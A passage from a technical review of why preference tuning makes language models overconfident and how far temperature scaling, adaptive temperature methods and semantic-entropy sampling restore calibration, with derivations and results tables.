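Supervised fine-tuning did harm calibration in some cases, such as Zhu and colleagues' models trained on Alpaca. Log loss rewards calibration on text like the training data, and a small instruction set may be very different from exam questions. Log loss also stops rewarding calibration once the model begins to memorize, which Nakkiran and colleagues use to explain why image classifiers are sometimes badly overconfident. Developers often keep training a classifier while its error rate falls, even though its log loss on new images has started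 to rise, but they stop training a language model before that happens. Three passes over a small instruction set seem closer to how classifiers are trained, which would help explain why ECE kept rising in Zhu and colleagues' runs.

### What reward maximization does to a probability

In RLHF the model is a policy, a probability distribution *π* over responses to a prompt. The penalty for drifting from the starting policy *π₀* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, multiplied by a strength *b*. Training maximizes the expected reward minus this penalty:

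$$\max_\pi \; \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \; - \; b \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

To find the best policy, differentiate with respect to each *π(y)*, with a multiplier *λ* that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. At the optimum, *r(y)* − *b* log(*π(y)*/*π₀(y)*) − *b* − *λ* = 0. Solving for *π(y)* gives

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/b}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y')\, e^{r(y')/b}}$$

The optimal policy is the starting policy times exp(reward/*b*), renormalized. This operation is called exponential tilting.

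Suppose a calibrated starting model gives one answer to a question a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.3. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns nothing, the average rewards are also 0.7 and 0.3. With *b* = 0.1, the first answer's weight is 0.7 × *e*⁷ and the second's is 0.3 × *e*³, a ratio of about 127 to 1. The first answer's probability therefore rises to 0.992, though it is still right on only 70% of such questions. With *b* = 1, the rewards have less effect and the probability rises only to 0.78.

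Nakkiran and colleagues' adjustment is also an exponential tilt. In pretraining, a tilt lowers the loss only if it brings confidence closer to accuracy. In reward training, the size of the tilt depends on the difference between the rewards and on *b*, and neither has to be related to how often the answer is right. If the starting model is calibrated, raising the probability of its top answers this way can only increase the log loss.

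*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that *b* is typically between 0.01 and 0.1 for RLHF and DPO. This value means little without the scale of the rewards, because the formula uses only the ratio of the two. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states as a theorem that, without any penalty, the optimum is to give the highest-reward response every time.

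DPO has the same optimum. Rearranging the formula gives *b* log(*π*/*π₀*) as the reward that a policy implies (up to a constant), and DPO trains this implied reward to be higher for the preferred response than for the rejected one. If each pair appears in the data with only one winner, the loss keeps falling however wide the gap between the two rewards becomes. In practice, only limited training and the need to fit many other pairs with the same weights keep the gap from growing further.

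The example assumes a reward that is as uncertain as the model, but a reward that is always correct can have the same effect. With such a reward, accuracy would rise along with confidence if the policy could learn the right answer to each question. However, a policy can respond only to differences it can detect. Across a group of questions that look alike to it, the average rewards are still 0.7 and 0.3, even if each reward is a correct 1 or 0. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers should therefore push in the same direction on problems that the model can't reliably solve.

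### The probability of saying and the probability of believing

Someone rewarded only for right answers does best on average by always giving the answer they think is most likely. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and there are two possible answers with 70% and 30% chances of being right. Giving the first answer with probability *q* scores 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4*q* on average. Mixing the answers 70 to 30 therefore scores 0.58, and always giving the first scores 0.70. A person who thought Jefferson was 70% likely to be right would say "Jefferson" every time a quiz asked for one name, so their consistency would not show that they were certain.

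On this view, the tuned model's 0.992 is the probability that it says the answer. The base model's 0.7 was a forecast, because log loss rewards accurate forecasts. Preference tuning turned the same output into a decision about what to say, and the probability of saying an answer need not match how often it is right. I think this is the right way to read the formula, and it makes the loss of calibration much easier to understand.

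By the usual definition this is a loss of calibration, because that definition doesn't depend on how the confidence arose. A user who reads 0.992 as the chance of being right will get a wrong answer on three questions in ten. For repair, though, the cause matters. If training changed only what the output is used for, the 70/30 split might still be recoverable from the model by some other route. The small changes in accuracy that Hu and colleagues found in the Gemma and Qwen models are compatible with this but don't establish it, because a model can keep its best answer while losing the information about how likely that answer is to be right.

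The formula combines a forecast with a decision. Under the same assumptions, with rewards equal to the chance of being right and *b* = 0.1, a starting confidence of 0.55 becomes 0.77, 0.70 becomes 0.992 and 0.90 becomes 0.99996. These numbers are far too high, but they keep their original order, so the ideal optimum would preserve discrimination. Real rewards are noisier and training stops short of the optimum, so the formula doesn't guarantee the order in an actual model.

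The best-guess argument is also limited to option probabilities and sampling-based confidence, both of which measure how often the model would give an answer. It does not excuse miscalibrated verbalized confidence. If a model writes that it is 95% sure of answers that are right 60% of the time, the statement is false. Rewarding best guesses gives the model no reason to make that statement, though a reward model that favors confident wording might.

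### Preference collapse

A related explanation is preference collapse, in which the tuned model almost entirely disregards what the minority of raters prefer. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. Suppose 51% of raters prefer one response to another. A reward model that represents the raters perfectly gives that response a slightly higher reward, and maximizing the reward without a penalty makes the language model produce it every time.

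When tuning uses a KL penalty, the 2024 paper attributes the problem to the starting model. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry rule, in which the difference between two responses' rewards equals the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. With *b* = 1, the tuned model's odds between two responses are then the starting model's odds times the raters' odds. If the starting model favors a response 99 to 1 and raters prefer the other one 70 to 30, the tuned model still favors the first response by about 42 to 1. When the researchers sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the starting model's relative preference was very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's was more even. They suspect this is due to differences in length, since the probability of a response is a product over its tokens and shrinks as the response gets longer.

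Slocum and colleagues blame a small *b*. If the starting model gives two responses equal probability and 80% of raters prefer one, *b* = 0.1 raises the raters' odds of 4 to 1 to the tenth power, so the preferred response gets 99.9999% of the probability.

For multiple-choice questions, the small *b* is the more plausible cause. The labels A to D are one token each, so length can't skew them, and a good base model's option probabilities are calibrated to begin with. The starting model still contributes to the overconfidence, because its probabilities and the raters' preferences may rest on much the same evidence. If both split 70 to 30 between two answers, the tuned model gives the first answer 0.84 even with *b* = 1, as though the evidence had been counted twice.

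In 2025, Xiao and colleagues argued that preference collapse carries over from pairs of responses to the options of a multiple-choice question, so that the model settles on one letter whether or not it is right. They showed that models are overconfident, but none of their experiments links the overconfidence to collapse. One could check whether the models that neglect minority preferences most are also the most overconfident on exam questions. Their remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning, trains on questions with known answers, so it could help even if collapse is not the cause.

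A model that matches its raters can still be miscalibrated. If 80% of raters share a misconception, the model gives 80% probability to a wrong answer. Slocum and colleagues write that their method can produce well-calibrated policies, but in that passage they mean policies that match the raters.

### Weakening the tilt

Soft Preference Learning, the method of Slocum and colleagues, is a useful test of the tilting account. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to text that the starting model finds likely, and it also keeps the policy spread out. The method weights these two effects separately, with *a* on spread (the entropy of the policy) and *b* on closeness. The optimum is then the ordinary optimum raised to the power *b*/*a* and renormalized. In the example that ended at 0.992, doubling the weight on spread lowers the probability of the first answer to 0.92.

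They started from a Mistral-7B model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning, trained several versions with *b* = 0.1 and different values of *a*, and measured option probabilities on MMLU and TruthfulQA. Ordinary DPO, where *a* equals *b*, was less well calibrated than the starting model. Raising *a* soon made the models better calibrated than the starting model, with accuracy similar to DPO's. These results are also shown in charts, without exact values.

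This is expected if the sharpness of the training target causes the overconfidence. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because flattening an overconfident model's probabilities tends to improve its calibration whatever caused the overconfidence. The gap between ordinary DPO and the model it started from is more informative.

### Uncertainty about the answer and about the format

He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, start from a different observation. A model facing a multiple-choice question has two things to settle: which option to pick, and whether to begin with a letter at all or with something like "Let's think step by step". They write the probability of a response *y* as a product, where *F* is its format:

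$$p(y \mid x) = \underbrace{p(y \mid x, F)}_{\text{answer}} \times \underbrace{p(F \mid x)}_{\text{format}}$$

If a base model would begin its answer with an option letter 40% of the time and would then choose B with probability 0.7, the raw probability of B is 0.28. The model looks underconfident only because of the format.

To measure the two parts separately, He and colleagues wrote the options as "(A)", "(B)" and so on. The probability of the opening parenthesis shows how likely the model is to use the format, and the probabilities of the letters after it show the model's uncertainty about the answer. Base models gave the format a low probability without worked examples. Adding five examples raised that probability, and the resulting confidence was well calibrated.

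The aligned models, Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat, were overconfident with or without examples. The examples changed the format of their answers but hardly changed their calibration. With conversation-style prompts, the examples did affect calibration, but the models remained overconfident. This makes it less likely that the calibration gap between base and aligned models comes only from testing aligned models in an unfamiliar format.

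He and colleagues also tracked confidence in two models through training. In a Llama model, confidence rose during supervised fine-tuning and again during PPO. In a Mistral model, it stayed the same during supervised fine-tuning and jumped with DPO. The Mistral result agrees with what Nakkiran and colleagues found for the same model family, though they measured a different kind of confidence. The PPO result conflicts with Zhu and colleagues' finding that PPO did little further harm, and it supports the suspicion that LoRA had protected the model Zhu and colleagues used.

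In their most informative experiment, they trained Llama-7B on an artificial task, in which it had to pick which of four options matched a word in the question. They used supervised fine-tuning and DPO, with three versions of each: one trained only the answer format, one trained only the choice of letter, and one trained both. In format-only DPO, for instance, the preferred response was "(A)" and the rejected one was "It's (A)", so both gave the same answer. They then measured calibration on MMLU, which was not used in any of the training.

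Format-only training made the model much more likely to start with the parenthesis, but left its accuracy, confidence and ECE close to those of the base model with worked examples. Every version trained on the choice of letter became overconfident on MMLU, and DPO on the choice alone was the worst. He et al. conclude that ordinary alignment training confuses uncertainty about format with uncertainty about the answer, because it is meant largely to teach a style of response but its examples also differ in their answers, so it shifts the answer probabilities too.

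### What separates the explanations

Preference tuning changes the probabilities of the answers, and a change of format alone does not explain the lost calibration. The format-only runs show this for option probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues' results suggest the same for open questions, because their DPO model was still miscalibrated when answers were grouped by meaning, which discards the wording. Reward tilting, preference collapse and the confusion of the two uncertainties are different explanations of why the probabilities change.

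Reward does not easily explain the supervised run that trained only the letters. That run used log loss, with no reward for best guesses, and the model still became overconfident. The most likely reason is that the word-matching task is easy. The model learned to be nearly certain, which is calibrated on an easy task, and carried that over to MMLU, where it was overconfident. The same thing could happen on a larger scale when fine-tuning data consists mostly of confident, correct responses. The result also weakens the best-guess argument a little, because the DPO runs didn't reward answers to MMLU questions either. The change in those runs looks more like a general shift toward extreme probabilities than a sensible decision about each question.

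Tilting helps explain why DPO on the letters did more harm than supervised training on the same task. Log loss stops changing the model's confidence once it matches accuracy, while DPO on pairs with a single winner can keep widening the gap between the winning and losing answers. The two explanations fit together fairly well, since the mixing of answers and format explains how training aimed at style reaches the answer probabilities, and tilting explains how far preference tuning then pushes them.

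How much each cause contributes in a real aligned model is still unclear, because He and colleagues tested only one 7-billion-parameter model, using LoRA and an artificial task. A better test would be to run DPO on ordinary preference data, restricted to pairs whose responses give the same answer and differ only in style. If the model still became overconfident on exam questions, the mixing of answers and format could not be the main cause.

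## How much does temperature scaling restore?

Temperature scaling, which divides a tuned model's logits by one number, T, can remove most of the calibration error on questions like those used to choose T. When T was chosen using a different kind of text, scaling helps much less and sometimes makes calibration worse.

### Choosing T

For options with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ and original probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$, the rescaled probabilities are

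$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A T of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, a larger T moves them closer together, and a smaller T moves them further apart. The form on the right, which Mattei and Loureiro give for cases where the logits are unavailable, uses only the probabilities. Both forms give the same result because the logarithm of each option's probability differs from its logit by the same constant, which cancels. The calculation therefore works on any probability, including a percentage the model writes about its own answer.

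A developer chooses T by recording the probabilities the model gives to the options on questions with known answers that it did not train on, then finding the T with the lowest average log loss. Suppose the model gives one of two options a probability of 0.992 on each of a large group of questions, and that option is correct on 70% of them. The log odds are 4.8 at 0.992 and 0.85 at 0.70, so the best T is 4.8 divided by 0.85, or about 5.7.

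Mattei and Loureiro prove that the log loss is a convex function of 1/T, so even a simple search will find the minimum unless the model gets every fitting question right. In that case, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the rescaled model becomes completely certain of every answer. Fitting on too few questions, or on questions that are too easy, can therefore make an overconfident model even more overconfident. A simple safeguard they mention is to forbid T below 1.

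### What T leaves unchanged

Temperature scaling keeps the options in the same order, so the model's top answer and its accuracy don't change. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only linear rescaling of the logits that always leaves the top answer unchanged.

With two options, confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits. Dividing every gap by the same T keeps the questions in the same order of confidence, so AUROC does not change.

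With three or more options, temperature scaling can change how questions rank by confidence. Suppose one question's options have probabilities 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and another's have 0.58, 0.41 and 0.01. At T = 2 the top probabilities become 0.46 and 0.51, which reverses their order. Flattening lowers the top probability more when the other two options both have moderate probabilities than when one has a high probability and the other has almost none. AUROC can therefore go up or down a little.

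All this applies to a single choice among listed options. When a model writes a longer answer, T acts on each token separately, which is different from flattening the probabilities of whole answers. Mattei and Loureiro give a toy example with two tokens in which raising T over part of its range makes the whole text less varied, because it moves probability toward a first token with only one likely continuation.

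### Even and uneven sharpening

A single temperature T would restore all the lost calibration if tuning had sharpened every distribution by the same amount. For example, if tuning raised all the probabilities to the power 2.5 and rescaled them to add up to 1, a split of 0.7 to 0.3 would become 0.89 to 0.11, and T = 2.5 would restore the original split exactly.

If tuning raised the probabilities to the power 5 on some other questions that also started at 0.7 to 0.3, their top answers would have a confidence of 0.986. T = 2.5 would lower it only to 0.84, which is still too high for answers that are right 70% of the time.

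If the fitting set held equal numbers of both kinds of question, the T with the lowest log loss would be about 4.1, which would give confidences of 0.63 and 0.74 and an ECE of only about 0.06. But no single T can make the two confidences equal, even though the model is right equally often on both kinds.

The idealized formula for reward training sharpens probabilities nearly evenly. In the earlier example, where 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90 became 0.77, 0.992 and 0.99996, a temperature of T = 5.7 brings them back to 0.55, 0.70 and 0.86. So if real training followed the formula, a single temperature would restore most of the lost calibration.

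Kadavath and colleagues found early evidence that a single temperature can be enough to restore calibration. Setting T to 2.5 largely fixed their badly calibrated RLHF policy on all three tests they tried. They note that this matches an earlier result on gender bias, where RLHF policies scored about the same as a base model at a lower temperature. A T of 2.5 undoes the effect of running a model at temperature 0.4, so the RLHF policy behaved roughly like the base model at 0.4.

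Kadavath and colleagues call this a quick experiment, and their evidence is a set of calibration curves. They also warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot fix. Developers have probably trained newer models much more intensively than this 2022 policy, so the result is weak evidence about models in use today.

### One temperature per model on a moderation task

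In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) fitted one T for each of six open instruction-tuned models. (This is not the Hu who compared the base and aligned Gemma models.) The benchmark combines seven content-moderation datasets into about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. For each item, the model chooses between (A) flagging it as unsafe and (B) not flagging it. Hu fitted T on a random half of the items, measured ECE on the other half, and repeated this for 20 random splits.

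The last two columns of the table give the share of wrong decisions, first on all items and then on only the half with the highest confidence, as if a person reviewed the rest.

| Model | Best T | ECE before | ECE after | Errors, all items | Errors, most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 | 25.5% | 12.0% |
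| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 | 46.4% | 33.2% |

Every model was overconfident, and scaling with a single temperature cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Most of the models had little miscalibration left afterward. With about 700 answers in five to ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of roughly 0.03 to 0.04 by chance.

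Temperature scaling doesn't change the errors in the last two columns, because there are only two options. It therefore has no effect on how much human review helps, which varies widely between models. OLMo-2-7B needed the smallest correction and had one of the lowest starting ECEs, but reviewing the least confident half of its answers cut its error rate by only about a quarter. The same review cut Qwen2.5-32B's error rate by two thirds.

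Llama-3.1-8B has the largest remaining error because it is biased toward flagging items, which T can't correct. It flagged 85% of the harmless items. It was almost perfectly calibrated on harmful items (ECE 0.030), but its ECE on harmless ones was 0.730. A larger T moves all its probabilities toward 50% but never changes its preference from (A) to (B). Adding a constant to the logit of (B) could do that, but it would change some of the model's decisions as well as its confidence.

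The benchmark has no base models, so it can't show how much of the overconfidence came from preference tuning. A temperature fitted on it may also be wrong for a real moderation service. Most content sent to such a service is presumably harmless, so a model that flags too much would be wrong more often there than in a test where half the items are harmful.

### Fitting T on general text

Hu fitted and tested each T on the same kind of decision, but a general assistant answers questions of every kind, and a developer would prefer a single T for all of them. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, fitted T on Alpaca GPT-4, a set of varied instructions with high-quality answers, and tested it on other tasks. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the ECE on MMLU fell only from 0.298 to 0.270.

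Their explanation is that the tokens that matter most for calibration, such as those containing an answer or a fact, make up only a small part of ordinary text. The log loss averages over all the tokens in a response. If tuning made the answer tokens very overconfident but hardly affected the articles, punctuation and stock phrases around them, the T that minimizes the average loss would be close to 1, and the answers would stay overconfident. The sharpening is uneven, as in the example above, but here the answer tokens are a small minority of the fitting data.

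*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the two kinds of T can differ. They fitted T for four aligned models on Alpaca and again on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and three science and medical sets. They measured ECE on other questions from the same multiple-choice collection.

| Model | ECE, no scaling | T from Alpaca | ECE | T from multiple choice | ECE |
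|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 0.178 | 0.53 | 0.251 | 2.18 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.85 | 0.095 | 1.42 | 0.029 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 1.48 | 0.061 | 1.98 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 2.00 | 0.274 | 6.44 | 0.056 |

When T was fitted on questions like those in the test, the ECE was below 0.06 for all four models. Fitting T on Alpaca instead raised the ECE for two of them. Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu got a T of 0.53, which nearly doubles its logits and makes an overconfident model more confident. Its probabilities must have been too low for the Alpaca data and too high for the exam questions, so no single T could have suited both. Requiring T to be at least 1 would have prevented the harm to Llama and Vicuna, but T would then have been 1, which leaves calibration unchanged.

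The Alpaca figure for OLMo-2-7B was almost as good as the other one, so a T fitted on general text can work. But the Alpaca data alone can't confirm that it does. That takes labelled questions of the right kind, and anyone who has those could use them to fit a better T.

### A different temperature for every token

Xie and colleagues' method, adaptive temperature scaling, predicts a separate temperature for each token. It adds one transformer layer, built like the model's own layers, on top of the model's last hidden state (the internal representation from which it computes the logits). The new layer outputs one number *s* for each position in the text, and the method multiplies all the logits at that position by *e*ˢ, which is the same as using T = *e*⁻ˢ. Because all the logits at a position share one temperature, the ranking of possible next tokens does not change. Training changes only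 the added layer.

The loss depends on whether the model's top token matches the actual next token. If it does, the loss is the usual log loss, multiplied by 1 − *α*. If it does not, the loss pulls the probabilities toward a uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary *V*, with weight *α*:

$$\ell = \begin{cases} -(1-\alpha)\,\log p(\text{correct token}) & \text{if the top token is correct} \\[4pt] -\dfrac{\alpha}{|V|}\displaystyle\sum_{v \in V} \log p(v) & \text{if it is not} \end{cases}$$

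The value of *α* sets how confident the result should be. Suppose the top token is right with probability *q*. If the method could produce any distribution at all, and the vocabulary is large, the loss would be lowest when the top token's probability is

$$\frac{q(1-\alpha)}{q(1-\alpha) + (1-q)\alpha}$$

At *α* = 0.5, the target equals *q*, which is calibrated. For a token that is right 70% of the time, the target would be 0.95 at *α* = 0.1 and 0.61 at *α* = 0.6. Xie and colleagues used 0.5. On MMLU, the ECE kept falling as *α* rose, from 0.197 at 0.1 to 0.113 at 0.6, but they report that performance began to worsen at 0.6 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-text answers. They seem to have chosen 0.5 partly based on the same tests on which they report results.

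The layer was trained on the same Alpaca GPT-4 data that had given a poor single temperature T. The table gives the ECE on MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. For the free-text answers, confidence is the average token probability of the response.

| Model | Test | No scaling | Single T | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
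| | TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | MMLU | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.092 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.061 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.484 | 0.443 | 0.192 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | MMLU | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.254 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.372 | 0.313 | 0.165 |

The adaptive method had the lowest ECE in all nine rows, usually by a wide margin. Flexibility alone doesn't explain this, because vector scaling, which gives every token in the vocabulary its own multiplier and constant, slightly increased the ECE on MMLU for all three models.

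The new loss also mattered more than the extra layer. With a single T, Llama-2-7B-Chat's ECE on MMLU was 0.270. Xie and colleagues' extra layer reduced it to 0.226 when trained with ordinary log loss and to 0.125 when trained with the new loss. Their ablations do not include a single T fitted with the new loss, so they do not show how much the extra layer is needed.

The results look weaker by Brier score. Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 32.2% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly, so always forecasting 32.2% would give a Brier score of 0.218. The adaptive method lowered the model's Brier score from 0.480 to 0.264, which is still worse than this constant forecast. For Llama-2-13B-Chat on TriviaQA, the method cut the ECE from 0.150 to 0.061 but left the Brier score unchanged at 0.200, while a single T lowered it to 0.185. Accuracy did not change, so the adaptive method probably lost some discrimination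 there as it improved calibration.

Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, where a single fitted T gave better calibration and discrimination than adaptive scaling. They tested three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions and calculated confidence from groups of sampled answers that share a meaning. They argue that the adaptive layer overfits to filler tokens, while a single T has to reflect the uncertainty of the whole answer.

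Both sides base their main argument on filler tokens. The choice of fitting data probably explains much of the disagreement. Lamb and colleagues refitted T for each set of questions, and short answers to similar questions contain much less unrelated text that could skew T. Xie and colleagues fitted T once on general instructions and applied it to several unrelated tests. If this is right, a single T is a good choice when the fitting data match the task, and an adaptive method is worth its extra parameters otherwise.

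### Bilevel calibration

Jin and colleagues try another way to make one adjustment work across tasks. Their method, CALM, changes the model's weights together with a set of temperature-like adjustments. Each token in the vocabulary gets its own multiplier and constant in the logit calculation.

The training has two levels. The lower level fits the weights to minimize ordinary log loss on training examples, given the current adjustments. The upper level changes the adjustments to raise the entropy of the model's predictions on held-out inputs, which makes the predictions less concentrated and requires no correct answers. Raising entropy alone would push the model toward uniform guessing, but the lower level limits this by keeping the weights close to the best available for the training loss.

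An exact solution would require second derivatives for billions of weights. CALM approximates it by taking 20 gradient steps on the training loss to estimate how low that loss could go. It then moves the weights and adjustments toward higher entropy, correcting them whenever their loss rises too far above the estimate.

Jin and colleagues trained CALM on Alpaca and tested it on the multiple-choice questions. The ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.105 for Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu, from 0.058 to 0.038 for Vicuna-7B and from 0.335 to 0.082 for Mistral-7B. For OLMo-2-7B, it fell from 0.112 to 0.088, but a single temperature fitted on Alpaca did better, at 0.061. These results support the idea that training on general text can improve calibration on exam questions, but they have several weaknesses.

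- Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. A version of CALM with one multiplier and one constant for all tokens kept the accuracy at 59.9%, but its ECE was 0.314, hardly better than no repair.
- Over three random seeds, the average ECE was 0.149 for Mistral-7B, with a standard deviation of 0.121. For Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu it was 0.110, with a standard deviation of 0.085.
- They chose CALM's learning rates for each model by the lowest ECE, and the values in that selection are the same as those in the main results. CALM therefore seems to have benefited from the labelled multiple-choice questions that its Alpaca training was supposed to do without.

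Anyone who has labelled questions of the right kind can fit T on them directly. When Jin and colleagues fitted both temperature scaling and CALM on the multiple-choice data, temperature scaling with a single T gave the lower ECE for all four models. For Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu, the ECE was 0.022 with temperature scaling and 0.175 with CALM. Temperature scaling also took less than a minute on one graphics processor, while CALM took about two hours.

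CALM was also tested on free-text answers. For this test, it was trained on one set of factual questions and evaluated on TriviaQA, with confidence measured as the agreement among 20 sampled answers. The average ECE over the four models was 0.067 with CALM and 0.085 without it. The test had only 300 questions, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### What the repair needs

Temperature scaling requires the probability of each option and a set of labelled questions of the same kind the model will face, but not the model's weights. Adaptive scaling also requires the hidden states, and CALM requires training the model, so outsiders can use those two methods only on open models.

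Even the option probabilities are not always available. In Hu's tests, OpenAI's API returned them for GPT-4.1-mini but not for GPT-5.4-mini, a reasoning model, so Hu could not compute the same ECE for that model.

The need to fit T on questions like those the model will be asked is harder to avoid. OLMo-2-7B's best T was 2.0 on Jin and colleagues' exam questions and 2.7 on Hu's moderation task. For other models, the best T differed far more between exam questions and general text. A hospital that uses a model for one kind of question can fit T on a few hundred labelled examples, but a company that offers a general assistant has no single set of questions to fit on.

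Repeated sampling can estimate a model's probabilities when a provider hides them, but temperature scaling can do little with the estimates. If a tuned model gives its answer a probability of 0.9999, a hundred samples will almost always all be that answer. The estimated probability is then 1, and dividing logits by T cannot lower it. A hundred samples are too few to measure the small probabilities of the other answers, which would distinguish this question from one where the answer has a probability of 0.992.

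## Does the spread of repeated answers still show the model's uncertainty?

Asking a model the same question many times shows how much its answers vary, even without access to its probabilities. In aligned models, this variation still separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well on factual questions. It is less reliable as an estimate of the chance that an answer is right, and it can't reveal an error when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

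### From a set of answers to a number

Sampling-based confidence, the share of the largest group of answers with the same meaning, ignores how the remaining answers are spread. The entropy of the groups takes all of them into account. It is zero when all the answers agree and rises as they spread out. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced this second measure as semantic entropy:

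$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x), \qquad p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the question, *c* is a group of answers with the same meaning, and *s* is an answer in that group. Suppose a model gives ten answers to the question about the third US president, of which six are Jefferson, three are Adams and one is Monroe. If we use these shares as the probabilities, the three terms are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, so the semantic entropy is 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Ten answers with different meanings would give 2.30 nats.

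Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, given the question. Kuhn and colleagues tested for this with a small model trained to recognize when one sentence follows from another. On 300 answers they labelled by hand, the model matched their labels about 93% of the time for TriviaQA and 95% for a reading-comprehension set.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues used a larger language model to group the answers. They still found cases where the model split answers that a person would probably merge, such as "1998" and "1 October 1998" for the launch date of a television service.

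Semantic entropy values from the two papers are not comparable. Farquhar and colleagues weight each group's log probability by the group's probability, as in the formula. The 2023 paper takes a plain average over the groups, which would give 1.34 instead of 0.90 for the example. When a provider hides token probabilities, Farquhar and colleagues estimate each group's probability from its share of the samples, as the example does, and report similar results.

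### What sharpening does to the spread

Suppose a base model gives three answers with different meanings probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Tuning then raises these to the power 2.5, the amount of sharpening that temperature scaling had to undo in Kadavath and colleagues' RLHF policy. Rescaled to sum to 1, they become 0.84, 0.15 and 0.01, and the semantic entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.47. If the top answer to such questions is right 60% of the time, its accuracy stays at 60% while the model's confidence in it rises from 60% to 84%.

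Drawing more samples measures the 0.84 more precisely but does not correct it, because the samples come from the sharpened distribution and share its overconfidence. This fits the overconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues found in many instruction-tuned models with 50 samples per question.

If the sharpening is similar across questions, their order mostly survives, and the spread can still indicate which answers to check.

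The number of samples limits how much of this order we can see. Even a hundred samples can't reliably distinguish a probability of 0.992 from one of 0.99996, and ten are too few even when the sharpening is much milder.

If the model gives an answer 97% of the time, ten samples will all agree in about three cases out of four. Ten identical answers are good evidence only that the model gives that answer more than roughly 74% of the time, since a lower share would produce them less than 5% of the time. Ruling out a true share of 97% by the same standard takes about a hundred identical answers.

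### Finding errors in chat models

In their main test, Farquhar and colleagues used six chat and instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They asked 400 questions from each of five sets, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and arithmetic word problems. For each question they drew ten answers at temperature 1 to measure spread, and one at temperature 0.1 to judge whether the model was right.

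The table shows how well each method predicted errors, averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set.

| Method | What it uses for each question | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Ten samples, grouped by meaning | 0.790 |
| P(True) | Ten samples, shown to the model before it judges one of them, plus up to 20 labelled examples | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping | Ten samples and their token probabilities | 0.691 |
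| Classifier on the final hidden state | Hidden state, plus 400 labelled questions for training | 0.687 |

The wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than the right one in 78% to 81% of pairs across model families. Most of the gain over plain entropy comes from grouping answers by meaning, because plain entropy rises whenever a model words the same answer in different ways.

These figures measure only ranking. An entropy of 0.47 is not a probability, so entropies must be mapped to probabilities before ECE can be computed. The experiment also included no base models, so it can't show whether alignment training made the spread of answers less informative.

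Huang and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B and its chat version in the same way, and their results are more useful for that question. They sorted answers into bins by uncertainty and compared each bin's rank by uncertainty with its rank by answer quality. The average difference is the rank-calibration error, which is zero if quality falls steadily as uncertainty rises. They ran both models on three sets of questions at temperature 0.6 and scored quality in four ways. In 11 of the 12 comparisons, semantic entropy had a lower rank-calibration error for the chat model than for the base model.

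At least for this older 7-billion-parameter model, alignment did not destroy the ranking of answers by uncertainty. Huang and colleagues also prove that if answers are either right or wrong, a decreasing function can turn any uncertainty measure with zero rank error into a perfectly calibrated confidence score.

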